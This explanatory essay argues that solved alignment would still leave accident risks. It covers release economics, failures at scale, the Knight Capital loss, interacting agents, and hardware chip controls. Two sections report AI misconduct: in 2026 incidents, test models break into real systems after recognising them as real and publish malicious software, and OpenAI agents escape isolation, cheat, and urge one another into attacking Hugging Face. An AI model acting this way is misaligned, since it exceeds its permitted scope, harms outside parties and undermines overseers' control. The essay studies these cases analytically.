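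A method may also work on today's systems and fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues discuss Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot also known as Sydney, whose behaviour was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have improved its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not, because the episode did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. The technique might have hidden the problem, and it would not necessarily work on more capable systems. Developers can add to the confusion by "safety-washing", or doing work mainly to look safe.

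The case most relevant to a world that believes it has solved alignment appears only in a footnote, where Guest and colleagues consider safety work that removes some of a system's risks while decision-makers fail to realise that others remain. A government that heard "alignment is solved" might conclude that AI was safe and drop its precautions against misuse and malfunction, even if the announcement was true and nobody meant to mislead it.

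Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, and that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system they have misjudged. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo a mistaken judgement about a model's alignment after publishing the weights.

### The dangerous valley in numbers

Better alignment can increase the danger even when nobody is mistaken about it. In the "dangerous valley", releasing a system is worthwhile for the developer but not for society. Guest and colleagues give no numbers for the valley, so the ones here are illustrative.

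Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit of 10, all of which goes to the developer, and that a catastrophic failure causes a loss of 1,000. The developer bears 5 per cent of that loss, or 50, and other people bear the rest. If *p* is the chance of such a failure, the developer gains on average from release only if 10 is greater than 50*p*, so *p* must be below 20 per cent. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains on average only if 10 is greater than 1,000*p*, so *p* must be below 1 per cent. The valley is the range between 1 and 20 per cent, where release benefits the developer on average but society as a whole loses on average.

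| Chance of failure | Developer's expected result from release | Society's expected result from release | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 300 = −290 | No |
| 10% | 10 − 5 = +5 | 10 − 100 = −90 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 10 − 0.25 = +9.75 | 10 − 5 = +5 | Yes |

If the system has a 30 per cent chance of failure, the developer does not release it and nobody is harmed. If safety research cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the developer releases the system, and society's expected result falls from zero to −90. The expected result becomes positive only when further research brings the chance below 1 per cent.

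A false sense of security makes the valley wider. A developer that believes the chance of failure is 10 per cent when it is really 30 will release a system that is a bad bet even for itself. Having more developers also raises the risk, since any one of them can release a system without the others' agreement. If five developers each release a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent.

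The second system problem and the valley can also combine. Suppose alignment is solved at the frontier, and the leading systems have a chance of failure below 1 per cent. A less advanced developer has a system with a 30 per cent chance of failure, which makes it too unreliable to sell. The developer copies the easy half of the leaders' method, which reduces the chance to 10 per cent, and then puts the system on the market, so partial adoption does more harm than no adoption would have.

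How much the valley matters depends on who benefits. In the example, the developer receives the whole benefit, but a useful AI system also benefits the developer's customers and their customers. If the total benefit were 100 and the developer still received only 10, release would be good for society below a 10 per cent chance of failure, and the valley would shrink to the range between 10 and 20 per cent. If the total were 300, society's limit would be 30 per cent, and the developer would hold back systems worth having. Someone who thinks that AI's benefits go mostly to the public, and that its worst accidents are modest, has good reason to doubt that there is a valley at all. For catastrophes on the scale that worries Guest and colleagues, it seems more likely that the losses the developer does not compensate would exceed the benefits that go to others.

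Some remedies change the developer's calculation. If the developer had to bear half of the loss instead of 5 per cent, it would release the system only if the chance of failure was below 2 per cent. Guest and colleagues also propose licences for risky models and mention a "windfall clause", under which developers redistribute profits above some very high level. A developer that had to give away 8 of its 10 would release the system only if the chance of failure was below 4 per cent. Protecting weights and limiting access to very large computing clusters, which they propose as remedies for bad principals, would help here too, because fewer developers could then push society into the valley. Guest and colleagues note that limits on clusters might concentrate power.

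### Why the method might spread anyway

One objection is that developers would adopt a working method without anyone enforcing it, because an AI that misunderstands or ignores its instructions is a bad product. Guest and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to use them. For example, developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback both to improve summaries and to make models decline harmful requests.

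However, commercial demand favours some kinds of alignment more than others. Customers can quickly tell whether a chatbot has summarised a contract properly, but hardly any will find out how it behaves in a situation that arises once in ten million conversations. The part of a method that improves ordinary service will therefore probably spread quickly, while the part that prevents rare disasters will probably spread slowly or only under pressure. This kind of partial adoption can lead into the valley.

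The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. This suggests that safety methods spread more slowly than ability does. But some of the safety gap comes from releasing the weights, since no company can enforce its limits on copies that other people run. The comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to worse training.

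Success may attract careless imitators, as in dynomight's story. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted its attention sharply towards AI products. Guest and colleagues cite this as a case in which a useful system led a rival to invest more, but it doesn't show that such rivals will be careless.

Leading developers might also give the method away, since a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI could harm them too. Guest and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has expressed some intention to help developers share sensitive findings. Open-weight models can also help because, as AISI points out, some safety research requires access to the weights. Sharing would overcome secrecy and make the method easier to adopt, but it would do less about developers who rush and nothing about people who intend harm.

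The remaining hope is that the careful developers stay ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, might fall as much as nine months behind, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. It attributed this mainly to tighter US rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and to American developers' improved defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's measurement a few days later still put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind.

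A longer lead would give the leaders more time to persuade others to adopt the method, or to prepare defences with the help of their own aligned systems. But it would be hard to argue from such a lead that hardware controls are unnecessary, because Tom's Hardware expects limits on chip access to be one of the two things that lengthen it. A nine-month lead is also temporary, and dynomight argues that a head start could solve the second system problem by itself only if no other AI could ever catch up. There is little sign of such a lead so far, because open-weight models have kept matching the leaders' earlier scores within months, and the computing power needed to reach a given score has kept falling.

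## How could an aligned AI still cause an accident?

Accidents can still happen even if every developer uses a working alignment method and nobody wants to do harm. A system with good aims may be wrong about the facts, misread an instruction or run on badly configured equipment. It may also make an error that is too rare to be noticed in testing but common enough to matter over millions of tasks. Several systems that each behave well may also do damage together.

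### False beliefs and unclear instructions

Suppose an AI system orders heating oil for a school. Its records show a 5,000-litre tank, but the school installed a smaller one last summer and nobody updated the records. The system orders 4,000 litres and the tank overflows. The outdated records caused the spill, and better alignment would not have prevented it because the system already had the same goal as the school.

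Some facts can't be known in time, however good the records are. Großmann imagines an AI helping a pharmaceutical company adjust how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related kind of binding, and the same knowledge now has a dangerous use as well as a medical one. The system could not have taken this into account, because the pathogen may not have existed when it did the work.

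Unclear instructions cause a different kind of error. A hotel manager about to have the third floor painted tells an AI assistant to "clear the third-floor bookings". She wants it to move the guests to other rooms, but it cancels their reservations. Großmann points out that a person's intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. This is one reason he wants the target fixed in advance.

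He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what a person could have known at the time, not only by its outcome. The same test helps distinguish malfunction from misalignment in an AI accident. We need to know what information the system had when it acted and what its principal had made clear.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Software can do great damage without goals. In 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning because of a faulty software installation. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

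Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

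When trading opened on 1 August, the switch started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, where the old code was still present, and those servers began to fail in the same way.

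From about eight o'clock that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

Nobody at Knight wanted the loss, and the program had no aims that better training could have corrected. An aligned AI could also be installed incorrectly, act faster than its operators can follow, and be connected directly to a market. But a capable AI doing the same job might have noticed that it was buying the same shares repeatedly. Knight's loss is therefore good evidence of what a faulty setup can do at high speed, but it is poor evidence of how often an AI system would let that happen.

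### Rare errors at scale

Großmann argues that nearly perfect alignment may not be good enough, because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures if people use a system often enough. Suppose that AI systems carry out 100 million tasks a day and that one task in ten million ends in a serious failure. These numbers are illustrative. They give

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10 serious failures a day,

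or 3,650 a year. To have only one a year, the developers would have to reduce the failure rate to one in 36.5 billion.

Even a serious failure rate of one in ten million would be hard to confirm before release. If failures are independent and the tests resemble real use, a developer needs about 30 million tests without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that level.

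Ten serious failures a day might still be an improvement over people doing the same work. If people failed once in a million tasks, they would cause 100 serious failures a day, and handing the work to AI would prevent 90 of them. Großmann accepts that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. The total alone is therefore a weak argument for controls. Whether the failures happen separately or all at once matters more.

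Human errors are usually scattered because people have different training and habits. Copies of one AI model are far more alike, so a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The 3,650 failures might therefore happen at a rate of ten a day, or they might all happen on the morning a supplier changes its invoice format. The average rate is the same, but few repair services could cope with all the failures at once.

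Identical copies are also poor at checking one another. Suppose three inspectors each miss a dangerous fault once in a thousand cases. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in a billion cases. If they are copies of one model that see the same photographs and always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, as often as a single inspector would. Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they may receive different information and their answers vary from run to run.

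An organisation can try to prevent failures or to limit the damage each one does. At Knight, a second technician would have made the failure less likely, and the SEC believes a simple double-check could have prevented it. A working limit on Knight's trading would have reduced the damage. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

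Knight could have learned this in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that fault but didn't consider whether it could stop erroneous orders with other causes. A limit on size doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause.

Suppose an AI system that pays a company's bills makes 100 wrong payments a year, of which 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. Halving the number of errors reduces the average yearly loss from about $10.1 million to about $5 million, but the company still loses $10 million in a single payment every two years on average. If the bank instead refuses any payment above $50,000 without a signature, and the person asked to sign spots the mistake, the system makes as many errors as before but the yearly loss falls to $99,000. However, someone must then sign for every large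 payment, including the correct ones.

Better alignment and training mainly reduce the number of failures, while limits on what a system can spend or connect to mainly reduce the damage each one does. This is a reason to keep some outside limits even if alignment is solved everywhere. Like the example of the overloaded transmission line, this argument supports limits on permissions and networks more than limits on chips.

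### When many aligned agents interact

Suppose 200,000 customers of a small bank each have an AI system that manages their savings. A false rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, and each system concludes that its customer should withdraw before the others do. Once enough of them are withdrawing, that conclusion is correct. The bank has lent out most of the money, so it fails within the hour, and the last customers in the queue cannot get their savings.

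Each system acted in its principal's interest, but none was aligned with the customers as a group. Solving alignment at the frontier, so that systems reliably follow their principals, would not prevent the run on the bank. If alignment were solved everywhere, systems with broadly good aims might hold back for the sake of the other customers, but each would need some assurance that the rest would too.

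Großmann's general claim is that alignment does not "compose". A guarantee about each member of a group is not a guarantee about the group, and a guarantee about a group of AI systems may fail once the group deals with people and institutions. He gives several experiments in support:

- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite position.
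- Shen and colleagues used models trained on the written principles that Anthropic sets for its Claude models. Organisations made up of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics.
- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal. Private communication could still lead them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group, though talk of collusion did not always lead to collusion.
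- Bajaj and colleagues kept the models and their instructions the same and changed only the order in which agents interacted, which could substantially alter the group's decision.

Großmann notes that the studies use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the bad results may therefore come from flaws the agents already had. The experiments support the conclusion that safety training for individual agents does not reliably produce groups that behave well. They do not measure how often fully aligned agents would do harm together. The bank example better supports the claim that such agents could do harm, though it is only an argument.

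A single system can also form a harmful feedback loop with the people around it. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on software that predicts where crime will happen. The police send more officers to an area, the officers observe more crime there, and the software uses those observations to send still more officers. The loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they patrol. This can happen without anyone intending it, because every step looks reasonable to the person taking it.

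### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The company found them in July 2026 when it checked 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, a rate of about one in 23,500.

In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that the network was a simulation without internet access. But the machines did have internet access, because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

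Four of the six runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

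These runs show both malfunction and misalignment. Anthropic had given the model a false belief at the start, but a model that keeps attacking a company after recognising that it is real has good reason to think its principal would object. Anthropic judges the model more leniently, on the grounds that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge. Either way, four copies of one model made the same mistake and failed to correct it, as we would expect if copies tend to fail alike.

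Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a program that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious one with the same name and published it on PyPI, the real public library of software for the Python programming language. The program was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

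Early in the run, Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing the program on the real internet would be a real, unacceptable attack. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. If the model sincerely held this belief, the incident was a malfunction. But the belief was convenient because it allowed the model to continue. Anthropic also thinks that, whatever the model believed, it went further than it ideally should have, including by trying to obtain money for a phone number. The incident is best described as a malfunction with signs of misalignment.

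The clearest malfunction came from an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. This suggests that the model's mistake was believing the target was fictional, and that its aims were not at fault.

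Anthropic considers all three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and it was still discussing an outside review when it published. But a correct setup would have prevented every break-in. Anthropic also thinks the model would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Correcting the setup and clarifying the instructions don't require progress on alignment.

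### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident prompted Anthropic's review. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from the independent AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

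OpenAI had made several mistakes. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The company had not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also acknowledges in its technical report that staff looked into suspicious activity on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

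The agents also acted on a false belief. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but thought an automatic scorer would check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

Despite these malfunctions, the attack itself was misalignment. The instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in the target software. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway. METR worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so some details may be wrong. But OpenAI reaches the same conclusion about its own models, and lists cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals as forms of misalignment that contributed to the attack.

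The attack is weak evidence about what aligned systems would do, because an aligned agent given an impossible task would presumably have reported that it could not finish. OpenAI's mistakes would then have wasted only some computing time, and Hugging Face would not have been attacked. People who expect alignment to prevent most serious accidents can fairly cite this case as support.

The case does show how agents can weaken one another's restraint. One agent hesitated because the attack would cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Aligned agents could make a similar mistake if they could not tell whether a message came from their principal. Here, though, the agents had plenty of other evidence that their principal did not want the attack.

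### Would a capable AI notice and stop?

One objection is that an aligned AI would want to avoid accidents, and a capable one would notice when it was unsure and stop to ask. The 2026 incidents partly support this objection. Anthropic's research model, the newest of the three models, stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, but they are consistent with more advanced models behaving better. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible or broken.

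Stopping when unsure would probably prevent many accidents. A capable system handling the hotel bookings would ask the manager what she meant. But the research model stopped only after it had broken into a company, and Mythos 5 raised the right doubt, then dismissed it in its reasoning. The system that ordered heating oil was never unsure, because its records were unambiguous, though wrong.

Making a system more cautious also makes it interrupt its principal more often. Suppose AI systems carry out 100 million tasks a day, ten of which would end in serious failure, and stop to ask about one task in a thousand. People must then answer 100,000 questions a day. Even if the systems ask about all ten of the dangerous tasks, that is 10,000 questions for each serious failure, and anyone who has approved the first few hundred may stop reading them carefully. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance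 when the system is steering a ship into harbour.

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, and a system can try to avoid accidents and still misjudge the risk of one. If a "sufficiently capable" AI is defined as one that never misjudges its own uncertainty, then it would know exactly when to ask, but this assumes far more than that alignment has been solved.

The objection is weakest when the harm comes from AI systems interacting. In the bank run, each system is right that its customer should withdraw, so none would have a reason to stop and ask. Someone who can see all the withdrawals, such as the bank or its regulator, has to be able to halt them.

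## How can rules be enforced through AI chips?

A bank can halt withdrawals because they all pass through its own computers. A government that wants to limit what people do with AI chips lacks that control, because the chips sit in the owner's building, often abroad, and the owner decides what runs on them. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports or restricts its use, would give outsiders some control over the chip.

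Designers normally protect a chip's owner from outsiders. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a chip is used to enforce rules, the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to it.

Most proposals depend on a private key, a secret number stored inside each chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed them. A device's signed statement about its identity or the software it runs is called an attestation.

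### Checking where a chip is

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 10,000 AI chips, and the American regulator that approved the sale wants to check that they are still there. A server in Singapore that the regulator trusts sends a chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and since the number is new each time, nobody could have recorded the reply earlier. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

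That time limits the distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is no farther from the server than

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km.

The island of Hainan in southern China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a chip there would need nearly 20 milliseconds to reply. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere farther north. The chip is usually much closer than the reply time implies, because signing takes time and internet signals rarely take the most direct route.

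A chip's owner can easily delay its reply. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that covers Malaysia and much of China, so the reply can't show which country the chip is in. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that such a wide range of possible locations would look suspicious. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden country if its replies can't rule that out. That would be hard on an honest owner with a bad connection, and they list false alarms among the unsolved problems.

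Replies that arrive sooner than expected are more worrying, because they can make a chip seem closer to the server than it is. To get a finer estimate than the physical limit, a regulator has to make assumptions about the usual detours and congestion on the internet, which an owner with a private line or a satellite link can avoid. Signals also travel through air and space at almost 300 km per millisecond, so if the owner might use such a link, the regulator can safely conclude only that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km. That still rules out Hainan, but it would be less helpful for checking a buyer close to the Chinese border.

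Using several servers in different places narrows down the chip's location, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A difference of 32 km changes the round trip in fibre by only about a third of a millisecond. This is usually accurate enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not the building.

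The check does not work on a chip that is switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using it to decide which sites to inspect. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If the Malaysian company rents its chips over the internet to a customer in Shanghai, every reply will still come from Malaysia.

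The scheme depends on the private key staying secret. If an owner could copy the key to a device in Malaysia, that device could answer location checks for a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

### How ready location checks are

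Location checks are the most mature of the mechanisms discussed here. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100, which already contains the necessary key. IAPS estimates that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. It would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

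In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called a proposed American requirement to track chips "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the requirement. He recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the demonstration with the H100 makes it plausible.

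Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, customers install the software themselves, and the software estimates chips' locations partly from network delays. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about the number that O'Gara and colleagues gave as typical for training a single leading model.

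Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the Fleet Intelligence software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. A smuggler would not install it, and a chip's failure to report is a warning sign only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting. Until someone does, the software mainly helps honest customers show that they are following the rules.

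CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen have studied what location checks could add to export control enforcement. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) introduces their report as an account of what the methods can and cannot do. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that timed signals were the cheapest method CSET considered. Congress is discussing two alternatives, inspections of the buyer's premises and sworn statements from companies. Sworn statements provide little assurance about the buyers who matter most, though they would probably cost even less than timed signals.

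### A licence that runs out

A location check can reveal that somebody has moved a chip, but the chip goes on working. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before going online. The licence here is a small digital file, unrelated to the paper licence that allows an exporter to ship goods. O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a scheme could work:

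1. The issuer, which might be a regulator or the manufacturer, writes a licence that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain amount of computation. The issuer signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. It rejects a licence made out to another chip, or one with an old serial number.
3. A meter on the chip counts the computation. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, are a good measure because they are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify.
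4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner supplies a new licence.

The owner can load the licence file by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection. The issuer does not need to find a missing chip either, because it can refuse the next licence. The issuer could also require a recent location check for renewal, since a check does not enforce anything on its own.

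The size of each licence matters because a buyer who moves chips to a forbidden country can keep using them until the licence runs out. Computing power is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up most of an AI computation. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and each licence covers 30 days at full speed, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the buyer moves the chips the day after renewal, together they can still perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they stop. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The buyer could finish a training run more than twice that size.

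With one-day licences, the thief would get only about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. But the issuer would have to supply 3.65 million licences a year for this one buyer, and a fault in its system could stop honest customers' work within a day. A licence lasting a week or two might be a reasonable compromise, though the right length depends on how quickly the issuer would learn of a theft.

A licence limits only how much a chip computes, so an owner who renews every licence on time can use the allowance for anything.

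Some commercial hardware already enforces rules. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, and many personal computers refuse to start with software that lacks the maker's signature. In *Part II* of a three-part study of chip mechanisms, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think it may be possible to add a simple licence to existing AI chips by changing their firmware, the basic software that controls a device. They warn that firmware is not fully secure against someone with physical access to the chip.

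The meter is the less mature part. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent because they were designed to find faults. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip. By Ansari's account, each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The chip has room for them, but somebody still has to design, test and manufacture the new version. Ansari rates tamper-resistant metering as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips have it.

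### A second processor that checks the first

A count of clock cycles doesn't show whether a chip spent a month training an AI model or forecasting the weather. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Interim Report* (2024) proposed a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), that could apply more detailed rules.

In this design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second processor, known in later versions as the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block them. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a sensor triggers a mechanism that erases the secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

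Some uses don't require a chip to destroy itself when someone tampers with it. If two governments want to check each other's past training runs, tampering only needs to leave traces that an inspector can find, because each government wants to avoid being caught. But a government that has promised never to exceed a limit might change its mind and break the seals openly. Others can rely on that promise only if breaking a seal also destroys the chip.

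The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules can change after the chip leaves the factory. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties sign them, such as five out of seven governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months, so a flexHEG chip would also have a kind of licence. To limit the signatories' power, an owner could always return to a minimal set of rules, such as a maximum number of connected chips.

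### Counting the computing power behind a model

Training compute is a rough indicator of what a model can do, and laws such as the AI Act use it to decide which developers have extra duties. For the 10,000 chips, the basic calculation is simple. If they run for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 s ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The company's chips pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days. An inspector who knew how many chips the company had and how heavily it had used them could calculate this without any special hardware.

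The inspector would still need to know how much of the work went into a single model. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for training, but in fact uses all of it for one training run. With the 10,000 chips, the developer would declare only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, safely below the threshold. A developer could also present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

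In the proposed solution, each guarantee processor keeps a log of all the computation that could have contributed to the data on its chip. When the chip sends data to another chip, it sends the log too. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher operation count. For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

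| Step | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

Chip A's total of 3,000 is correct. If each chip had kept only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and got 5,000, counting its own work twice. The logs are also small. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips, which is little compared with the data such chips already exchange.

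A developer could try to evade the count by finishing part of the training, exporting the partly trained model and bringing it back as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could certify the source of incoming data, or the guarantee processor could refuse large amounts of data below a certain age. If the chips stopped each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and accepted only data at least three months old, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take about ten runs and at least 30 months. A patient developer could still do it, but the delay would be severe in a field where open-weight models trail the leaders by months.

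The log can still miss some work, such as failed attempts to produce training examples, if no data from them reaches the final model. It also records only how much computation went into a model, not what the model learned.

### When flexHEG could be ready

FlexHEG is the least mature of these mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but unsure how secure it could be without making the chips much slower or more expensive.

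Petrie and Aarne argue that flexHEG should be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers plan to build so many data centres in the second half of the decade. But they estimate that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, this 3.7-to-7.9-year change would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

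Adding the guarantee processor and enclosure to finished chips would be faster. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the component that connects a chip to the network, since data already passes through it. But an added part is easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

Waiting has a downside because manufacturers keep selling chips without such functions. Ansari adds that these schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may decline over roughly the same period.

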